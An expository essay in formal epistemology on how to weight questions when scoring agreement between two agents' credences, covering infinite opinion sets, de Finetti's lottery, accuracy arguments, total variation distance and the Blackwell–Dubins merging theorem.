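# How to weight questions when measuring how far two sets of beliefs agree

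## What does it mean for two agents' degrees of belief to agree overall?

Measuring how far two sets of beliefs agree is a problem in formal epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies belief and evidence with mathematical tools. Two agents, which may be people, committees or AI systems, are easy to compare on a single question. If one thinks rain tomorrow is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 70% likely, they differ by 20 points. It is harder to combine their differences on many questions into one figure, or even to judge which of two agents is closer overall to a third. The answer depends on how much weight each question gets, and two weightings that both look reasonable can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agents.

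### Credences and the disagreement score

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as "it will rain in Paris tomorrow", and each proposition corresponds to the yes-or-no question of whether it is true. An agent's credence in a proposition is how strongly the agent believes it, measured from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has credence 0.5. An agent's credence function assigns a credence to every proposition on which the agent has a view. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, calls the set of those propositions the agent's opinion set; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls it an agenda. The set can be infinite. For example, anyone confident that Paris has fewer than twenty million inhabitants is just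 as confident, if asked, that it has fewer than twenty-one million, fewer than twenty-two million, and so on without end.

A credence function is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. For example, credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain are coherent, but credences of 0.6 in each are not, because exactly one of the two propositions is true, so the credences must add up to 1.

Now take two agents, P and Q, with credences pᵢ and qᵢ on question i. A weighting gives each question a share wᵢ of the total, never negative, and the shares add up to 1. The disagreement score is the weighted average of the distances between the two agents' credences:

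D(P, Q) = Σ wᵢ · d(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here d is the distance on one question, usually the absolute difference |p − q| or the squared difference (p − q)². Both run from 0 to 1, and so does D. Squaring makes large gaps count for more relative to small ones. A gap of 0.8 is four times a gap of 0.2, but its square is sixteen times the square of 0.2. The sum leaves out questions on which only one agent has a view. The formula also works for infinitely many questions, provided the shares still add up to 1, which means they cannot all be equal.

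A small example shows how much measured agreement depends on the weights. A reference agent has credence 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow in each of four cities, and two other agents, A and B, also have credences in these four propositions.

| | Paris | Lima | Oslo | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent's credence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A's credence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B's credence | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
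| A's distance from the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B's distance from the reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With equal weights of 0.25 and absolute differences, A's score is 0.20 and B's is 0.15, so B is closer to the reference agent. If Paris, Lima and Oslo instead get weights of 0.3 each and Nairobi gets 0.1, A's score falls to 0.08 and B's rises to 0.18. A is now closer, although no one's opinion about the weather has changed. If the other three cities split the remaining weight equally, A is closer when Nairobi's weight is below 0.2 and B is closer when it is above.

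If d is the squared difference, B is closer under both weightings (0.03 against A's 0.16, and 0.036 against A's 0.064), and A becomes closer only when Nairobi's share drops below 1/17, or about 0.06. So the choice of d also matters, because it changes the share at which A overtakes B, but there is still such a share.

### Comparisons that hold under every weighting

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. A is at least as close as B under every weighting exactly when A is at least as close on every question. If A is never further off than B, no weighted average of A's distances can exceed the same average of B's. Conversely, if A is further off than B on one question by some margin m, B is closer overall whenever the other questions have a combined weight below m/(1 + m), because distances on those questions cannot exceed 1. Squaring preserves the order of distances, so the condition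 is the same for absolute and squared differences.

Being closer on every question is a demanding requirement. If A and B were each equally likely to be closer on any given question, independently of the others, one of them would be closer on all four with probability 1/8. For twenty questions, the probability is about 1 in 520,000. It should be higher for real agents because their opinions are more correlated than that: someone well informed about the weather in Oslo probably knows something about the weather in Bergen. Even so, we can't count on one agent being closer on every question in a long and varied list.

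One could say that one pair of agents agrees more than another only when it agrees more on every question, and that in all other cases there is no fact about which pair agrees more. In *The Measure of Knowledge*, Treanor (2013) considers the related problem of what it is for one person to know more than another, and points out that a comparison need not rest on amounts. Perhaps one stone is harder than another just because it can scratch the other and the other cannot scratch it. But Treanor doubts that people's knowledge is often incomparable, and one of his cases counts against requiring an advantage on every question. Suppose brain damage wiped out everything he knows except what he knows about his hometown and its people. An ordinary reader would clearly know more than he did, even though he would presumably still know plenty about the town that the reader did not.

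Treanor's case can be put in terms of weights, though Treanor does not do so. Anyone who finds the comparison obvious is giving the hometown questions fairly little weight relative to everything else. A wide range of weightings would give the same answer, but they must reject some, such as one that puts almost all the weight on the names of the town's streets.

### Davidson on maximizing agreement

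The American philosopher of language Donald Davidson faced this problem when he asked what it takes to understand a speaker from scratch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates it with an example from W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker whose language the interpreter doesn't know calls out "Gavagai!" Which sentences the speaker holds true depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson proposed that she assume he believes what she would believe in his place. She would believe that a rabbit had just gone by, so she takes that as her first guess at what "Gavagai!" means. This assumption is one half of what philosophers call the principle of charity. The other half is the assumption that the speaker reasons more or less logically.

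Neil Wilson, who introduced the principle in 1959, said to choose the interpretation that makes "the largest possible number" of the speaker's statements true. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson first wrote that a good theory of interpretation "maximizes agreement", then said in the next sentence that "optimize" might be a better word, since sentences are infinite in number. Treanor, who quotes the passage, traces the problem to that infinity. Suppose two rival interpretations each leave speaker and interpreter agreeing on infinitely many sentences and disagreeing on infinitely many others. Both lists of agreements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so neither is longer, and the interpreter can't choose between them by picking the larger number. "Optimize" avoids the false suggestion of a count, but it leaves open what the interpreter should optimize.

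In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson gave a different reason for distrusting numbers: there is "no useful way to count beliefs". This makes it unclear what it means to say that a speaker is right more often than wrong. The problem would arise even for a finite set of beliefs if nothing settles where one belief ends and the next begins. Davidson thought it somewhat better to speak of a presumption in favour of any belief that coheres with "a significant mass of belief". It is not obvious that this helps, since we would still need a way to measure that mass.

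Perhaps Davidson did not need a measure of agreement for his own purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the talk of maximizing agreement misleading. It says the interpreter wants the most coherent account of what the speaker believes, and should attribute a mistake to him when his history makes one likely. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, finds three versions of the assumption in Davidson's writings: that speakers largely agree with their interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are largely true, and that their beliefs, especially those prompted by their surroundings, are largely true. Ludwig settles on the third because only it shows the interpreter how to begin. If most of what the speaker believes about his surroundings is true, then a belief he forms whenever a rabbit appears is probably about rabbits.

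A rough "largely" seems good enough for that purpose, but it is too vague to determine which of two speakers agrees with the interpreter more when one shares her views on animals and the other shares her views on medicine.

### Accuracy as agreement with an omniscient agent

Philosophers and statisticians have proved a good deal about one special case of the disagreement score, in which one of the two agents knows every truth. This agent has credence 1 in each true proposition and 0 in each false one. Kelley calls these credences the omniscient credence function, and defines another agent's inaccuracy as the distance between that function and the agent's own credences. Squaring the differences and adding them without weights gives the Brier score, a standard measure for grading forecasts.

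If it rains in all four cities, the omniscient agent has credence 1 in rain for each. Measured by absolute differences with equal weights, A's inaccuracy is 0.30 and B's is 0.25. With weights of 0.1 on Nairobi and 0.3 on each of the other cities, A's inaccuracy is 0.18 and B's is 0.28, so which agent is more accurate also depends on the weights. Writers on accuracy allow for such weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cares more about being right about the fundamental constants of the universe than about the number of blades of grass on a lawn.

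Bruno de Finetti proved the field's best-known theorem for the Brier score, and later authors extended it to a wider family of measures. On a finite opinion set, every incoherent credence function has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out, and no coherent function has any such alternative. This holds for all positive weights, but the weights affect which alternatives are more accurate in every case. For example, an agent might have incoherent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, with squared differences as the measure of inaccuracy. Under equal weights, moving to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the inaccuracy from 0.26 to 0.25 whether or not it rains. With 0.8 of the weight on the first question and 0.2 on the second, the same move raises the inaccuracy from 0.20 to 0.25 if it rains. Moving to 0.56 and 0.44 instead would lower it whether or not it rains.

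With infinitely many propositions, the weights can determine whether coherence is enough to rule out a rival set of credences that always does better. Kelley reports a theorem of Walsh's that coherence is enough when the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. She also gives an example where it is not enough, in which every proposition has weight 1, so the weights no longer add up to 1. An agent is unsure about a whole number n and, for every N, has credence 1/√(N + 1) that n is at least N. These credences are coherent, but whatever n is, the proposition is false for every N greater than n. Each false proposition adds a penalty of 1/(N + 1), and these penalties sum to infinity. The agent would have done better to be certain of any particular number, even a wrong one, because the total penalty would then be finite.

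These results all concern disagreement with an omniscient agent, so they are directly relevant to the score D. More generally, with absolute differences and a fixed weighting, two agents' inaccuracies cannot differ by more than the disagreement score between them, so close agreement implies similar accuracy. However, two agents can be equally accurate and still disagree completely. Suppose two propositions are both true, one agent is certain that the first is true and the second is false, and the other agent is certain of the reverse. With equal weights, each has an inaccuracy of 0.5, but the disagreement between them is 1, the maximum.

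The parallel is limited because neither of two ordinary agents is the standard for the other. A low score against an omniscient agent means that an agent is right, but two ordinary agents may score low against each other only because they share the same mistakes.

The reasons for choosing a particular distance also change when we measure agreement between agents instead of accuracy. For accuracy, many philosophers insist on a proper scoring rule, a penalty under which an agent expects to do best by reporting its real credence. Absolute difference fails this test because an agent with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1. It may still be a fine measure of the gap between two agents. Squared difference passes the test, and it is also meaningful for two ordinary agents because (p − q)² is the extra Brier penalty that either agent expects from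 adopting the other's credence. For credences of 0.9 and 0.7, each agent expects an extra penalty of 0.04.

Other proper scoring rules do not give the same figure in both directions, and Kelley's definition of a divergence, the kind of distance her measures use, does not require symmetry. The logarithmic rule penalizes an agent by minus the natural logarithm of the credence it gave to whatever turned out true. Let P be certain of rain and Q have credence 0.5 in it. P expects that moving to Q's credence would add about 0.69 to its penalty. Q expects that moving to P's credence would add an infinite amount, because Q thinks there is an even chance of no rain, to which P gives credence 0. When one agent is omniscient, there is an obvious direction in which to measure. There is no obvious direction between P and Q, so anyone who compares them with the logarithmic rule has to decide whose expectations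 to use.

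## Why can't every question simply count the same?

Equal weights of 0.25 were at least possible in the four-city example, but equal weights are impossible for an infinite set of questions. An infinite set is called countably infinite if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each one eventually gets a number. The questions that anyone could ever write down form such a set, because a finite alphabet yields only countably many finite strings of letters.

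Now suppose every question has the same share w. If w is positive, any collection of more than 1/w questions has a combined share above 1. For example, if w is one in a million, a million and one questions exceed the total. If w is 0, the shares add up to 0 instead of 1. Shares can't be negative, so there is no uniform weighting.

The second half of this proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that a countably infinite collection of separate items has a share equal to the sum of their shares. The first half needs only finite additivity, the same rule for finite collections. The first half also rules out giving every question at least some fixed minimum share, however tiny, because the total would again pass 1. At most a hundred questions can have 1% each, at most a million can have a millionth each, and the shares of the rest must approach zero.

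### De Finetti's lottery

De Finetti thought countable additivity was at fault. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) presents his argument as a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. Someone who knows nothing about how the winner is picked has no reason to prefer one ticket to another, and so should at least be allowed to think them equally likely. No one objects to this in a finite lottery, or when the winner is a point on the line between 0 and 1. It would be odd to forbid it only in the countably infinite case, which lies between those two. De Finetti therefore gave each ticket probability 0, kept probability 1 for some ticket winning, and dropped countable additivity.

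One objection is that this person would lose money. If he values a bet on each ticket at nothing, he should be willing to give away a one-dollar bet on every ticket, and he is then certain to pay out a dollar. De Finetti replied that this assumes infinitely many bets must be fair together if each is fair alone, which is the point in dispute (Howson 2024, *Beyond finite additivity*). A second objection is that any real procedure for picking a whole number would favour small numbers. Bartha thinks this is inconclusive, because a claim about physical mechanisms does not settle what someone ignorant of the mechanism should believe.

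Neither objection has much force against a weighting of questions, because a question's share is neither a betting price nor a physical chance. But giving every question share 0 can hide disagreement. Suppose P and Q differ by 1 on the first question, by 1/2 on the second, by 1/3 on the third and so on, so that they disagree about everything. The first thousand questions together have share 0, and the gap on every other question is below 1/1,000, so the disagreement score is at most 1/1,000. The same reasoning with the first million questions shows that the score is at most a millionth. Since this works for any number of questions, the score must be exactly 0, the same as for two agents who agree about everything.

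Howson is more troubled by a puzzle that the mathematician Lester Dubins sent to de Finetti. A number will appear on a screen, and someone thinks it equally likely to come from de Finetti's lottery or from a source that produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Whatever the number is, it has probability 0 under the lottery and a positive probability under the other source. This person therefore knows in advance that seeing the number will make them certain it came from the other source, yet still puts the chance of that at one half. De Finetti said that such surprises seem paradoxical only until we get used to them, but Howson calls this one a real inconsistency. He proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does the proposition that all of them are true. De Finetti's lottery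 breaks this rule, because each ticket has probability 1 of losing but they cannot all lose. The puzzle would also arise for any weighting that also served as the probabilities for drawing test questions at random.

Someone who gives up countable additivity still faces the problem that there are too many uniform weightings. Howson cites Kadane and O'Hagan, who construct them in several ways. In one such weighting, the even-numbered questions together have a share of 1/2. We can get another by starting with a uniform weighting in which the multiples of three have a share of 1/3, then renumbering the questions so that the multiples of three become the odd numbers and the rest become the even numbers. Each question still has a share of 0, but the even-numbered questions now have a share of 2/3. Treating all questions alike therefore gives every finite collection a share of 0, but doesn't determine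 the shares of many infinite collections.

### Counting along a list

A more concrete way to treat questions alike is to list them, find the fraction of the first n on which two agents agree, and see what that fraction approaches as n grows. Mathematicians call the corresponding limit for a set of whole numbers its natural density. The even numbers have density 1/2, while the perfect squares have density 0 because only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares and they keep getting rarer.

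If every question in an infinite list counts the same, the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose P and Q each have an opinion on whether it will rain in Paris, and whether it will rain in Lima, on every future day without end. They agree perfectly about Paris but disagree completely about Lima, where P is certain it will rain every day and Q is certain it never will. If the list alternates between Paris and Lima, they agree on half the questions. If it has two Paris questions for each Lima question, they agree on two thirds, even though both lists contain every question exactly once.

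An ordering can produce any other proportion r between 0 and 1 by adding the next Paris question whenever the fraction of Paris questions so far is below r, and the next Lima question otherwise. The number of Paris questions among the first n then never differs from rn by more than 1, so the fraction approaches r. Measured agreement approaches 100% if Lima questions appear only in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because their share of the first n questions approaches 0 even though every one of them still appears. Some orderings give no limit. If positions 11 to 100 are all Paris, 101 to 1,000 all Lima, 1,001 to 10,000 all Paris and so on, the measured agreement keeps swinging between about 10% and about 90%.

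An order that seems natural for a narrow set of questions may not work for all questions. Going through these questions by date gives one half, and most people would probably accept that for such a narrow set. But we can't use dates to place questions about prime numbers or the history of Peru. Ordering questions by the length of their shortest description is more general, but the lengths depend on the language used for the descriptions.

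Comparing the sizes of the two infinite sets fails here, as it did for Davidson's interpreter. The Paris questions pair off one to one with the Lima questions, but also with all the questions in the combined list. This method counts a set as the same size as half of itself, so we cannot use it to distinguish agreement on half the questions from agreement on two thirds.

Park and Jung, in *Infinite Opinion Sets and Relative Accuracy*, reject averages along a list for another reason. In their example, a man called Paul has a favourite whole number. One agent gives credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to the number being 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. A second agent has the same credences with the first two swapped. If Paul's favourite number is 1, the first agent is closer to the truth on two questions and equally close on the rest. Yet their average accuracies along the list are equal in the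 limit, because the difference on two questions is divided by an ever larger number of questions and shrinks towards zero.

### Infinitesimal shares

Equal shares might be possible if they could be infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every fraction in the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Some consistent number systems contain such quantities, and philosophers have discussed using them for infinite lotteries, as in Wenmackers and Horsten's *Fair Infinite Lotteries* (2013). Bartha describes a version in which every ticket has the same infinitesimal probability, any finite number of tickets together still has an infinitesimal probability, and a special kind of infinite sum over all the tickets comes to 1. Roughly, this version treats the list of tickets as if it stopped at some infinitely large number H and gives each ticket probability 1/H.

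This does solve the problem of vanishing differences. Two agents who disagree on only one question now get a score slightly above 0, and in Park and Jung's example the first agent comes out ahead by an infinitesimal margin.

But infinitesimal shares depend on an arbitrary choice too. The even-numbered questions have a share of exactly 1/2 if H is even and slightly less if H is odd, and nothing about the questions determines which it is. That difference is infinitesimal and perhaps acceptable, but the order of the list makes a much larger one. The Paris questions have a share of about 1/2 if the list alternates between Paris and Lima, and about 2/3 if it has two Paris questions for each Lima question. Every weighting with equal infinitesimal shares involves an arbitrary choice like this, because rounding each collection's share to the nearest ordinary number gives one of de Finetti's many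 uniform weightings, in which each question has a share of 0.

### Adding up without averaging

Another option is to give every question a weight of 1 and stop requiring the weights to add up to 1. The score is then a total instead of an average, and it is often infinite. For example, the total is infinite whether two agents differ by 0.01 on every question or by 0.9.

Reasonable credences can also have infinite error. In Kelley's example, an agent has credence 1/√(N + 1) that an unknown whole number n is at least N, for every N. If n is 0, the first million false propositions add only about 13 to the total squared error, but the total grows without limit. Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, suggest that n might be the energy released when two particles collide, and that the agent's credences might match our best physical theory. If so, it's hard to blame the agent for the infinite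 error. Requiring countable additivity would not remove the problem, because these credences are already countably additive. The same problem arises in de Finetti's lottery, where someone who gives every ticket probability 0 also has credence 0 that the winning number is at most N, for every N, and is therefore completely wrong about infinitely many true propositions.

Kelley and Neth prove that the problem is widespread. Their theorem covers any countably infinite opinion set that includes, for every finite collection of possible worlds, the proposition that the actual world is one of them. It assumes that any infinite set of these propositions has infinite total weight, as it does when each has weight 1. Under these conditions, no credence function has finite error in more than one possible world. This is because, for any two worlds w and v, infinitely many of the propositions are true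 in w and false in v. If an agent's total error in w is finite, its credences in these propositions must approach 1, so infinitely many of its errors in v are close to the maximum. An agent torn evenly between two worlds has infinite error in every world. For every agent that is not omniscient, there is an omniscient credence function that is never less accurate and is more accurate in at least one world.

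A similar argument shows that equal weights would make the total disagreement between two ordinary agents either zero or infinite. Suppose both have countably additive credences on such a set, and their credences that w is the actual world differ by some amount m. Now take larger and larger finite collections of worlds that leave out w but eventually include every other world. Each agent's credence that the actual world is in the collection approaches 1 minus its credence in w, so the gap between the agents approaches m. Infinitely many gaps of nearly m add up to infinity. If two such agents differ on any proposition, they must differ on some single world, so their total disagreement is infinite and the score could show only whether two agents were identical.

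### Shares that shrink

The remaining option is to let the shares shrink fast enough to add up to 1. Sean Walsh's weights, 2⁻ⁱ for question i, do this, so the average squared error never exceeds 1. In the example with the unknown number n, it is about 0.19 if n is 0. However, the first question has half of the total weight, and the first ten have 99.9%. Kelley and Neth object that individual credences contribute unequally under these weights, whereas they contribute equally in many of the arguments about accuracy for finite sets.

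Under Walsh's weights, P and Q agree on two thirds of the total if the list alternates between Paris and Lima questions starting with Paris, on one third if it starts with Lima, and on six sevenths if it has two Paris questions for each Lima question. This still improves on natural density in one respect, because once every question has a fixed weight, we can add up the weighted distances in any order and get the same score. The arbitrary choice is now which weight each question gets.

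The first question doesn't need to get half the weight. If each weight were 99.9999% of the one before, the first question would have only a millionth of the total, and it would take about 4.6 million questions to reach 99%. But under every countably additive weighting of countably many questions, some finite list has all but an arbitrarily small share of the weight. This is because the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on add up to 1, which means that the sums w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ approach 1 as n grows. So for any positive number ε, however small, the first n questions have a combined share of more than 1 − ε if n is large enough, and all the others together have less than ε. Since no distance is greater than 1, those others add less than ε to the disagreement score. Some finite list of questions therefore determines the score to within one percentage point, even when there are infinitely many questions.

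De Finetti's main complaint about countable additivity was that it requires us to put nearly all the probability on some finite set of outcomes, "perhaps chosen arbitrarily". He found it strange that a purely formal axiom should do that. Bartha mentions a similar worry that Kevin Kelly raised about scientific laws. If a law has exceptions, anyone who accepts countable additivity must think the first one is far more likely to turn up within some finite stretch of the future than after it.

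The complaint seems weaker when it concerns weights. De Finetti did not want an axiom to determine his beliefs about lottery tickets. But weights express how much each question matters for some comparison, and someone who wants to know whether two doctors agree may be right to care about a few thousand questions and almost nothing else. We should worry more that the axiom doesn't restrict which finite list of questions gets most of the weight. For any such list, one weighting gives it 99% of the total and another gives it 1%, and both can give every question some weight. If two agents agree perfectly on that list and disagree completely on everything else, their disagreement score is 0.01 under the first weighting and 0.99 under the second.

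### Uncountable sets of questions

Some infinite sets, such as the points between 0 and 1, are uncountable, meaning that their members cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A uniform weighting can exist on such a set. Every item has weight 0, which causes no contradiction because countable additivity does not apply to uncountable sums.

Kelley extends her account of accuracy to these sets by including a measure over propositions in her definition of inaccuracy. Her example is a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads. The agent has a credence in every proposition of the form "θ is between a and b". Each proposition corresponds to a point (a, b) in a triangle, and Kelley weights a set of propositions by the area it covers.

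Giving equal weight to equal areas isn't neutral, because the weights depend on how we describe the propositions. Propositions that place θ below 1/2 occupy a quarter of the triangle. We can also describe the same propositions by the probability of getting two heads in a row, which is θ². θ is between a and b exactly when θ² is between a² and b², so each proposition corresponds to a point (a², b²) in a triangle of the same shape. The propositions that placed θ below 1/2 now place θ² below 1/4, and they occupy only a sixteenth of the area. Both weightings are uniform, but the first gives this set of propositions four times as much weight as the second.

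Differences confined to a set of zero area also disappear, as Kelley points out. Suppose one agent's credence that θ is between a and b is always b − a. A second agent has the same credences, except that it is 90% confident that θ is exactly 0.3, 90% confident that it is exactly 0.6, and so on for every other value. This is wildly incoherent. But the propositions about exact values all lie on one edge of the triangle, and an edge has no area, so the two agents have the same inaccuracy and a disagreement score of 0. This is why Kelley's theorem for uncountable sets supports only a weaker conclusion than usual, namely that an agent's credences should be coherent except perhaps on a set of measure zero.

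### How philosophers of accuracy have responded

Kelley thinks it is far from obvious that people have only finitely many credences, since a person can have credence 2⁻ⁿ that a coin would land heads n times in a row, for every n. Park and Jung think that excluding infinite sets without a reason merely avoids an awkward case.

Their own proposal is to subtract the two agents' accuracies on each question and then add up the differences, without first giving each agent a total. They took the idea from a gambling puzzle in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. One game pays 2ⁿ dollars if this happens on toss n, and another pays one dollar more. Both games have infinite expected value, so comparing the totals gives a tie, although the second game pays more whatever happens. If we subtract first, the second game is better by exactly one dollar. In the example of Paul's favourite number,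 the same method ranks the first agent above the second while counting every question equally. Bartha solves the lottery in a similar way. He says any two tickets are equally likely in the sense that a bet on one is a fair exchange for a bet on the other, even though no ticket has a probability of its own.

This works well when two agents differ on only finitely many questions, but when they differ on infinitely many, the order of the questions can matter again. Suppose A is more accurate than B by 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on across one infinite class of questions, and B is more accurate than A by 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on across another. If we alternate between the classes, the differences add up to about 0.69 in A's favour. If we take five questions from the second class for every one from the first, they add up to about 0.11 in B's favour.

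Another approach is to judge only parts of an agent's opinions. Schervish and colleagues proved that a credence function on a set of any size is coherent exactly when no finite part of it has an alternative that is more accurate in every possible world. Kelley and Neth doubt that finite parts are all that matters, since a whole can be irrational even if every finite part is fine. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, tries to answer this worry by tying accuracy to particular inquiries. Someone looking up the price of a flight to Mexico doesn't need her credences about the squirrels in her garden. Kelley calls the propositions relevant to an inquiry an epistemic context. She allows that some infinite sets may have no legitimate measure of overall accuracy, and asks only whether an agent is less accurate than she needs to be in some context that has one.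 On fairly weak assumptions, she proves that this is true of all incoherent agents and no coherent ones.

Kelley is also reluctant to save overall accuracy by shrinking the weights, because she finds it natural that every credence should have at least some fixed minimum importance, and weights that add up to 1 can't provide that. Michael Nielsen, whose work she discusses, gets a general result without requiring overall inaccuracy to be a weighted sum. Neither approach yields a way to choose weights for the disagreement score. Kelley's context-bound version would let us measure how far two agents agree about flights, or about medicine, but not overall.

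Equal weights do work on one kind of infinite set, a partition, in which exactly one of the propositions is true, as with "n is 0", "n is 1", "n is 2" and so on. Coherent credences on a partition cannot add up to more than 1, so the total squared error is never greater than 2, even if every proposition has weight 1. Kelley proves that on partitions, again, no alternative to coherent credences is always more accurate. Kelley and Neth reply that people also have opinions about combinations of these propositions, such as whether n is even, and that there is no good reason to forbid those opinions.

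The restriction may be easier to accept when measuring disagreement. If two agents have countably additive credences, their credences on the partition determine their credences in all the combinations. The absolute differences between their credences on the partition add up to at most 2, and half of that sum is the largest gap between their credences in any combination.

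## Can weights be avoided by looking at the largest disagreement?

Every rule so far has combined the gaps on many questions, and so has needed weights. We could instead report only the largest gap, which probability theorists call the total variation distance. For two probability functions P and Q, it is

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|

where A ranges over all events. An event is a set of possible outcomes, such as all the outcomes in which it rains in Paris, so each event corresponds to a proposition. The "sup" is the largest gap, or the value that the gaps approach if none of them is the largest. The distance is 0 if the agents agree about everything, and 1 if one agent is certain of something that the other is certain is false.

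In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart use this distance for inquiries that don't centre on a single event. Climate scientists, for example, may need to agree about sea levels, air temperatures and much else before they can agree on a policy.

The distance is easy to compute when there are only a few possible outcomes. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts assign probabilities to the four candidates in an election. The first expert assigns 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, and the second assigns 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. To find the largest gap, we take the candidates to whom the first expert gives the higher probability, which are the second and third. The first expert's credence that one of those two will win is 5/8 and the second expert's is 1/3, so the distance is 7/24, or about 0.29. Adding either of the other candidates to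 the pair would shrink the gap, and so would removing one of the two.

### What the largest gap has in its favour

A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. So if two agents have a total variation distance of 0.02, their disagreement score with absolute differences is at most 0.02 under every weighting. No smaller number would give the same guarantee, because some weighting puts nearly all its weight on an event where the gap is 0.02.

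The largest gap also doesn't depend on how we order or describe the questions. In Kelley's coin example, switching from θ to θ² changes the weights but not the set of events, so the largest gap stays the same.

Finally, if an action's payoff always lies between 0 and 1, the payoffs two agents expect from it differ by at most the total variation distance between their beliefs.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

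In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about this distance. Two agents start with different credences about an endless sequence of observations, then see the same observations and update by conditioning on them. Let P and Q be their initial credence functions, both countably additive. Suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that P gives positive probability to every event that Q does. Then, with Q-probability 1, the total variation distance between their updated credences about the entire rest of the sequence approaches 0. If each agent gives positive probability to every event that the other does, both give probability 1 to their opinions merging in this way.

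It matters whose beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives an example with a coin of unknown bias (its probability of landing heads). One agent thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The other thinks every bias between 0 and 1/2 is equally likely and rules out the rest. The second agent assigns probability 1 to merging, but the first assigns it only 1/2, because the distance will approach 1 if the bias is above 1/2.

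Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulated two agents who rule out no possible bias of the coin, but the first starts with credence 0.11 in heads on the next toss and the second with 0.89. The distance between them starts at 0.99. Across 80 simulated coins, with biases drawn from the first agent's initial credences, the distance averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000.

I think the theorem is the best argument for using the largest gap. If two agents meet its condition and see enough evidence, they will almost certainly end up close on every question at once, and then the choice of weights hardly matters. But the condition is much more demanding than it sounds, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that it is essentially necessary for merging.

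Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem in a way that shows more clearly how much it assumes. If two agents' opinions never merge, they repeatedly differ by more than some fixed amount about a coming event, and each time they can make a bet that both expect to win. By the law of large numbers, each is then certain of winning on average in the long run. One agent is therefore certain of an outcome that the other thinks impossible, which violates the theorem's condition. So agents who meet the condition must already agree about every long-run average of this kind, and Miller and Sanchirico call the condition "extremely strict".

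Having similar credences also doesn't guarantee that two agents meet the condition. Nielsen and Stewart point out that two agents fail it if one has credence 0.000001 in some event and the other has credence 0. Agents with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 in an event can still meet it.

Miller and Sanchirico (1997) prove in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* that if we pick two agents at random, on a very broad definition of "at random", there is no chance that they will come to agree even about the next observation. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, such agents must start at a distance of 1, because any smaller distance would leave some chance that they come to agree. So the largest gap is 1 for almost every pair picked this way, and we can't use it to tell which pairs are closer.

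### Two nearly identical coins

Miller and Sanchirico's main example shows how this can happen to agents whose opinions look almost the same. P is certain that a coin has probability 0.50 of landing heads, Q is certain that it is 0.51, and both think the tosses are independent. No evidence will change their minds. They differ by only 0.01 on each toss, but P is certain that the share of heads will approach 0.50 in the long run, and Q is certain that it will approach 0.51. They therefore disagree completely about whether the share will settle below 0.505, so their total variation distance over infinitely many tosses is 1.

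We can turn this into a bet. P pays Q 99 cents for each head and collects $1.01 for each tail. Each expects to gain one cent per toss, and is certain of averaging that in the long run.

The table shows how the largest gap grows with the number of tosses. The gaps for larger numbers of tosses are calculated with the normal approximation. The last column gives the relative entropy, explained below.

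| Number of tosses | Gap on each toss | Largest gap over all events | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 20 |
| Infinitely many | 0.01 | 1 | infinite |

With 10,000 tosses, the largest gap is on whether there will be more than about 5,050 heads. P has credence 0.16 in this and Q has credence 0.84.

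Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure that seems to need no weights. It is the extra penalty that P expects, under the logarithmic scoring rule, from adopting Q's credences:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w))

where w ranges over the possible outcomes. For one toss this is 0.5 ln(0.50/0.51) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.49), or about 0.0002 nats, a nat being the unit for natural logarithms. Exchanging P and Q gives almost exactly the same figure. Relative entropy adds up over independent tosses, so its total over infinitely many tosses is infinite.

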